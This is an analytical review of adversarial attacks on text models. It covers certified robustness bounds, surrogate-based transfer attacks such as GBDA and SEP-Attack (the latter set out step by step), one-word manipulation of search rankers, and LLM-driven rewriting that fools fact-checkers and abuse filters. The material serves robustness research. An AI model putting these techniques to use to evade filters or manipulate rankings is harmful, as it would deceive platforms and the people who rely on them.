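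Certificates for word replacements usually allow every word to change, but only to a word on a fixed list of synonyms. With eight synonyms per word, a 20-word sentence has $9^{20}$ versions, or about 12 billion billion. Interval bound propagation (IBP) avoids checking them one by one. It finds the lowest and highest value that each number in the embeddings could take, then uses these ranges to bound the output of each layer. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case, the text is certified. The bounds tend to be too wide, so the method often fails to certify texts that are safe.

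Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, train models to have small gradients and low curvature. Their proof bounds how much an output $F$ can change when the input numbers $x$ change by $\delta$:

$$|F(x+\delta) - F(x)| \le \sum_j M_j|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|.$$

$M_j$ is a limit on the gradient for input $j$, and $T_{jk}$ is a limit on the curvature. Both limits apply to every possible input.

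In a simplified case with one input number, suppose the correct class's lead $F$ is 2.0, $M$ is 3, $T$ is 4, and a synonym moves the input by 0.6. The gradient term is 1.8 and the curvature term is 0.72, so the bound is 2.52. This is larger than the lead, so it does not certify the text.

The gradient term alone is enough to bound the change in output. If the output can never change faster than 3 per unit, a move of 0.6 can't change it by more than 1.8. The curvature term can only loosen this bound, although Bouri and colleagues say that it gives tighter certificates. Curvature could help if the formula used the actual gradient at $x$ instead of the largest gradient anywhere. Penalising curvature may still make models harder to attack, but showing that would require experiments.

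Those experiments used three query-based word attacks. The table gives results for a convolutional network under one of them, PSO. GBM is an earlier method that limits only the gradient. The figures under attack are for 1,000 texts that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Training | Film reviews: unedited | Film reviews: under attack | Question topics: unedited | Question topics: under attack |
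|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.7% | 1.4% | 72.6% | 4.9% |
| IBP | 81.7% | 75.9% | 63.1% | 54.8% |
| GBM | 90.2% | 84.3% | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| S-GBT | 79.4% | 92.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% |

Bouri and colleagues call the 90.7% "certified robust accuracy", but it is the share of texts that survived one attack, not the share proven robust. It also excludes texts the model got wrong before any edit. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough figure for all texts. On question topics, this shrinks S-GBT's lead over GBM from 23.4 points to about 8. On film reviews, it puts GBM ahead, 76% to 73%.

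A proof would also cover only the chosen synonyms, here up to eight near neighbours of each word in ordinary embeddings. The three attacks take their words from other sources, so they can use replacements outside that list. The list may also include opposites, and a model certified for swaps between "good" and "bad" would have to give the same answer for both.

Bouri and colleagues derive their bounds for recurrent and convolutional networks, not for models like BERT. For their bidirectional recurrent network, they compute the bound only for the last step in each direction, so the bound alone does not capture the full effect of changing an early word on the output. The bounds also apply only when the number of words stays the same, so they do not cover inserting or deleting "not".

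## Attacking models whose gradients are hidden

Many classifiers are available only through a web service that returns a label or a score but does not expose the weights, so an attacker cannot compute their gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker can instead use a surrogate model's gradients to edit the text, then send the edited text to the victim model.

### Why an edit might carry over

A gradient describes only the model it comes from, so an edit built on one model may have no effect on another. The edit is more likely to work on both if they learned the same patterns from shared training data. Biases of this kind may have helped the trigger "nobody" work on a third model.

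Using a surrogate whose architecture is similar to the target's also seems to help. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) studies a related problem, in which an attacker uses a surrogate to choose which training examples to tamper with. Choices made with BERT, RoBERTa or DistilBERT carried over well among those three models, but those made with an older recurrent network generally worked less well on them.

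Transfer tends to need stronger edits than a direct attack, because two models that rely on the same clues may give them different weight. Suppose the correct class leads by 4 points on both models, and an edit shifts the victim's scores half as far as the surrogate's. An edit that just erases the lead on the surrogate shifts the victim's scores by only 2, so the correct class still leads there by 2. If the attacker keeps editing until the wrong class leads by 5 on the surrogate, the surrogate's scores have shifted by 9 and the victim's by 4.5, so the wrong class leads by 0.5 on the victim.

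Attacks are also harder when the surrogate and the victim use different tokenisers. The surrogate's gradient ranks swaps between its own tokens, but the victim may split the edited text differently, especially if it contains unusual strings. An attacker with several surrogates can't simply add their gradients, because token positions may not match when one model splits a sentence into 12 tokens and another into 15.

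### GBDA's transfer test

In 2021, Guo and colleagues optimised GBDA's token probabilities on a GPT-2 classifier for each of 1,000 texts. They then sampled up to 1,000 edited versions of each text from these probabilities and tested them on a BERT classifier until it misclassified one. The attack needed only BERT's labels, while the query-based attacks in the comparison also used its class probabilities.

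| Texts | Attack | BERT's accuracy, before → after | Average queries | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | GBDA, from GPT-2 | 95.1% → 8.8% | 107 | 0.69 |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 95.1% → 10.6% | 213 | 0.63 |
| Yelp reviews | GBDA, from GPT-2 | 97.3% → 2.6% | 43 | 0.83 |
| Yelp reviews | BERT-Attack | 97.3% → 5.1% | 273 | 0.77 |
| Long film reviews | GBDA, from GPT-2 | 93.0% → 8.5% | 116 | 0.92 |
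| Long film reviews | BERT-Attack | 93.0% → 11.4% | 454 | 0.86 |

GBDA had cut BERT's accuracy on AG News to 2.5% using the model's own gradients, so hiding them raised accuracy under attack by only about six percentage points. Probabilities optimised on GPT-2 also lowered ALBERT's accuracy on AG News to 7.5% and RoBERTa's to 10.7%.

The conditions favoured the attack because Guo and colleagues had trained the GPT-2 surrogate for the same task as the victim. A real attacker may not have suitable training data. The query counts also exclude the surrogate's computation, which processed 1,000 mixtures of tokens per text before the attack queried BERT.

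The limit of 1,000 attempts matters most. If each version had an independent 1% chance of misleading BERT, at least one of 1,000 would almost certainly succeed, but with ten versions the chance would be less than 10%. Guo and colleagues compared GBDA with other attacks, but not with random edits tried equally often, so the test doesn't show how much of the success came from GPT-2's gradients.

The edits also became less similar to the originals. On AG News, the average similarity of GBDA's edits was 0.90 when they only had to mislead GPT-2, but 0.69 when they had to mislead BERT. Guo and colleagues varied the weight of the similarity penalty and found that a weaker penalty produced larger changes that transferred better, while a stronger one required more queries to reduce the victim to the same accuracy. There is therefore a trade-off between hiding an edit and making it transfer. A large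 edit is more likely to disturb clues that both models use, whereas a small one can exploit a detail of the surrogate that the victim doesn't share.

### SEP-Attack: surrogates without gradients

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, argue that differences between tokenisers make gradient methods hard to transfer between text models. Their attack uses surrogates but no gradients. It swaps whole words for synonyms and reads only the probabilities that four surrogate models assign to each class:

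1. It deletes each word in turn to see how far the surrogates' combined lead for the correct class falls, and uses the results to decide which words to replace first.
2. It replaces words with the synonyms that reduce this lead most, and deliberately goes past the permitted amount of change.
3. It restores the original words whose return does least to undo the attack, until the text is back within the limit.
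4. It repeats this ten times for each of four ways of weighting the surrogates, which gives 40 candidates.
5. It makes small further changes to each candidate and sends the victim the ten that still mislead the surrogates best.

The last step is meant to reject edits that work in only one wording, since these may depend on a quirk of the surrogates. The table gives success rates against BERT, which Liu and colleagues attacked using ALBERT, RoBERTa, a recurrent network and a convolutional network as surrogates.

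| Texts | SEP-Attack, 10 queries | Best earlier transfer attack, 10 queries | Best query-based attack, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 70.2% | 38.0% | 63.1% |
| AG News | 58.8% | 22.4% | 40.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.0% | 42.7% | 45.9% |
| Long film reviews | 99.1% | 37.4% | 45.4% |

SEP-Attack did best in every row with a tenth of the query-based attacks' budget, but that budget of 100 queries is too small for some of them. TextFooler, which succeeded on only 18.8% of AG News items here, used an average of 357 queries per item in Guo and colleagues' test. The result shows that surrogates are valuable when queries to the victim model are limited, but it doesn't show that they beat an unrestricted search.

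Liu and colleagues also attacked two commercial sentiment services with 100 Yelp reviews, and succeeded on 64.1% at Alibaba Cloud and 75.3% at Google Cloud. Against three language models used as classifiers, the attack did better on reviews than on news:

| Victim model | AG News | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.7% | 65.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 64.4% |

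The more elaborate parts of the method seem to matter little. On AG News, random weights for the surrogates reduced success against BERT from 58.8% to 57.3%, and leaving out the final selection reduced it to 58.4%. Allowing more overshoot before restoring words mattered more, raising success from 50.2% to 58.8%. (For Yelp, the table on removing parts of the method gives the full attack 99.1%, which conflicts with 93.0% in the main results.)

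Liu and colleagues set the limit on change at 0.15, which is probably the share of words the attack may replace. That would allow up to 30 replacements in a 200-word review. They judge performance by success rate alone, so their main results don't show whether readers would notice the replacements or still give the review its original label.

### One added word in a search result

Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, attack search-ranking models by adding or replacing one word in a passage to move it up the results. They choose the word without gradients, taking the vocabulary word whose embedding is nearest to the average embedding of the query's words.

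Two of the three methods don't use gradients. One puts the word at the start of the passage, and the other substitutes it for the most similar word in the passage. The third uses gradients only to choose where to insert the word. Its loss measures how far the passage is from outranking its competitors. The method ranks positions by the size of this loss's gradient, tries the word at each of the top 20, and keeps the version with the highest score. The gradients come from the victim model itself, so this third method is a white-box attack and doesn't test transfer.

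The comparison includes PRADA, an attack that normally trains a surrogate of the ranking model and uses the surrogate's gradients to replace several words. Karmakar and colleagues gave PRADA the victim model's gradients too, to save computing time. The results are for one set of 43 queries, and the last two columns refer to the BERT ranker.

| Attack | BERT ranker: success | monoT5 ranker: success | Tokens changed | Similarity |
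|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 96.69% | 69.78% | 12.30% | 0.87 |
| One word, position chosen by gradient | 90.97% | 65.18% | 1.49% | 0.97 |
| One word at the start | 56.64% | 57.48% | 0.98% | 0.96 |
| One word replaced | 38.09% | 53.78% | 0.81% | 0.98 |

A single word succeeded nearly as often as PRADA's larger edits, but an attack counts as successful even if the passage rises by only one place. PRADA moved passages up the BERT ranker's list by an average of 17.84 places, compared with 12.97 for a single word placed using gradients.

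Choosing the word's position by gradient, rather than putting it at the start of the passage, added 34 percentage points on the BERT ranker but only about 8 on monoT5. Some of this gain must come from trying 20 positions instead of one, and testing 20 random positions would show how much. Adding a word at the start needs no access to the model, and it still worked more than half of the time on both rankers. A similarity of 0.97 is weak evidence of naturalness here, since a stray search term in the middle of a sentence would look odd to a reader.

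### Tests on recent language models

*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that collects the victim model's labels for 50 texts, trains a small surrogate model on groups of similar answers, and uses the surrogate's probabilities to choose synonyms. With one attempt per text, the attack changed GPT-4.1's label on 50.3% of short messages sorted by emotion and 50.8% of film reviews sorted into five grades. With five attempts, the rates rose to 75.2% and 80.7%. With one attempt against GPT-4o, it changed the label on 40.8% of messages and 32.0% of reviews.

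These rates probably make the models look weaker than they are, because any change of label counts, including one from "positive" to "very positive". The surrogate also learned very little about its victim, because three passes over 50 texts in batches of 32 allow only about six updates to its weights. So many labels were probably close to changing anyway. Relabelling the unedited texts would have shown how often labels change by chance.

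A study with coarser labels supports this reading. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier attack that uses fixed instructions to add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase. On tasks such as telling spam from ordinary messages, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o on at most 1.15% of texts.

Two studies from autumn 2026 attack Jev, a "decision model" that answers a question with a probability, an option or a score instead of writing text. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Jev's scores, without gradients, to build 10,093 character, word and sentence edits of 1,332 inputs, or about eight per input. They then sent the same edits to five other decision models. To check the edits, they had GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer each edited question, and an edit passed only if both gave the original answer.

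| Model | Misled by any edit | Misled by an edit that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% |

Transfer still works between models from 2026, but the checked edits misled the other models only a third to three-fifths as often as they misled Jev. The check removed about half of Jev's apparent errors and up to three-quarters of the other models'. It may be too strict on some tasks, such as predicting whether a market price will rise or fall, where the two checking models could easily miss the reference answer without any edit.

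Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, found the same version of Jev much harder to mislead by rewording. They allowed up to 256 queries to find a harmful synonym swap and 64 to find a paraphrase, and each method flipped at most 9.1% of correct decisions. Repeating the unedited questions flipped 0.17%, so even the small effects are not just random variation.

The difference between the two studies probably has several causes. Lan and colleagues count an input as broken if any of several attacks succeeds, while the 9.1% is for one method at a time. Hu and colleagues also took 586 of their 862 reference answers from Jev itself, keeping answers that stayed the same over ten runs. This would favour questions on which Jev's answers are hard to change.

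Stronger models also make mistakes on altered text when nobody has searched for the worst edit. In *Brittlebench* (2026), the most harmful kind of word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 6.49 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for the most harmful paraphrase. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy by 14.7 points in its "thinking" mode, with mathematical word problems the most affected. Both papers tested untargeted noise, so a targeted search should lower accuracy further.

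None of these experiments used a surrogate's gradients. They show that edits can transfer between recent models, but not whether gradients would help an attacker find better edits.

### Asking a language model to rewrite the text

Another approach is to ask a language model to rewrite the text without changing its meaning, tell it whether the victim model's answer changed, and have it try again if not. This needs no gradients, surrogate model or list of synonyms. It can also change sentence structure, which GBDA and SEP-Attack can't.

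Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, used GPT-4o to rewrite political claims to fool automated fact-checkers that look up evidence before judging a claim true or false. Within ten queries, the rewrites changed correct verdicts on 20% to 40% of claims for three modern systems. Four character- and word-level attacks, built on a RoBERTa surrogate, reached at most 3.9%.

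Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours rewriting, because only the rewriting method could learn from the real victim's answers. Even when its instructions were not revised, the rewriting method succeeded on 15% to 36% of claims, although it could submit several versions. The older attacks also target a single classifier, while a fact-checker can recover from an odd word by finding the right evidence.

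The rewrites were fluent but far from minimal. The originals averaged 103 characters, and successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer, with an edit distance of about 70 to 86. Perplexity fell from 207 for the originals to between 73 and 111 for the rewrites. Sultana and colleagues, who used a similar method on GPT-4o, found that a perplexity detector set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary texts missed at least 95% of the rewrites.

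Changes of meaning are a bigger concern. Bethany and colleagues' rewrites often added words such as "reportedly" and "might". Adding "reportedly" can turn a false claim that something happened into a true claim that people reported it, and the fact-checker would then be right to change its verdict. Sultana and colleagues noticed that their rewritten abuse was often milder than the original, so a filter may have been right to pass some of it. Both studies used language models to check that the rewrites kept the original meaning. Bethany and colleagues also used similarity scores, with thresholds based on human judgments of other rewrites, but nobody judged the successful rewrites.

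Rewriting therefore probably produces more natural text, while surrogate-based word edits keep more of the original wording. The evidence for naturalness is mostly low perplexity, and readers did not compare the two kinds of edit in any of these studies.

Sultana and colleagues spent about 7 cents per text on rewriting with GPT-4o. Bethany and colleagues spent 30 to 50 cents and 45 to 90 seconds per claim. GBDA took about 20 seconds per text on the attacker's own hardware. SEP-Attack's reported times were about 21 seconds for AG News and 245 seconds for Yelp reviews, presumably per text. At these prices, rewriting a million messages would cost at least $70,000.
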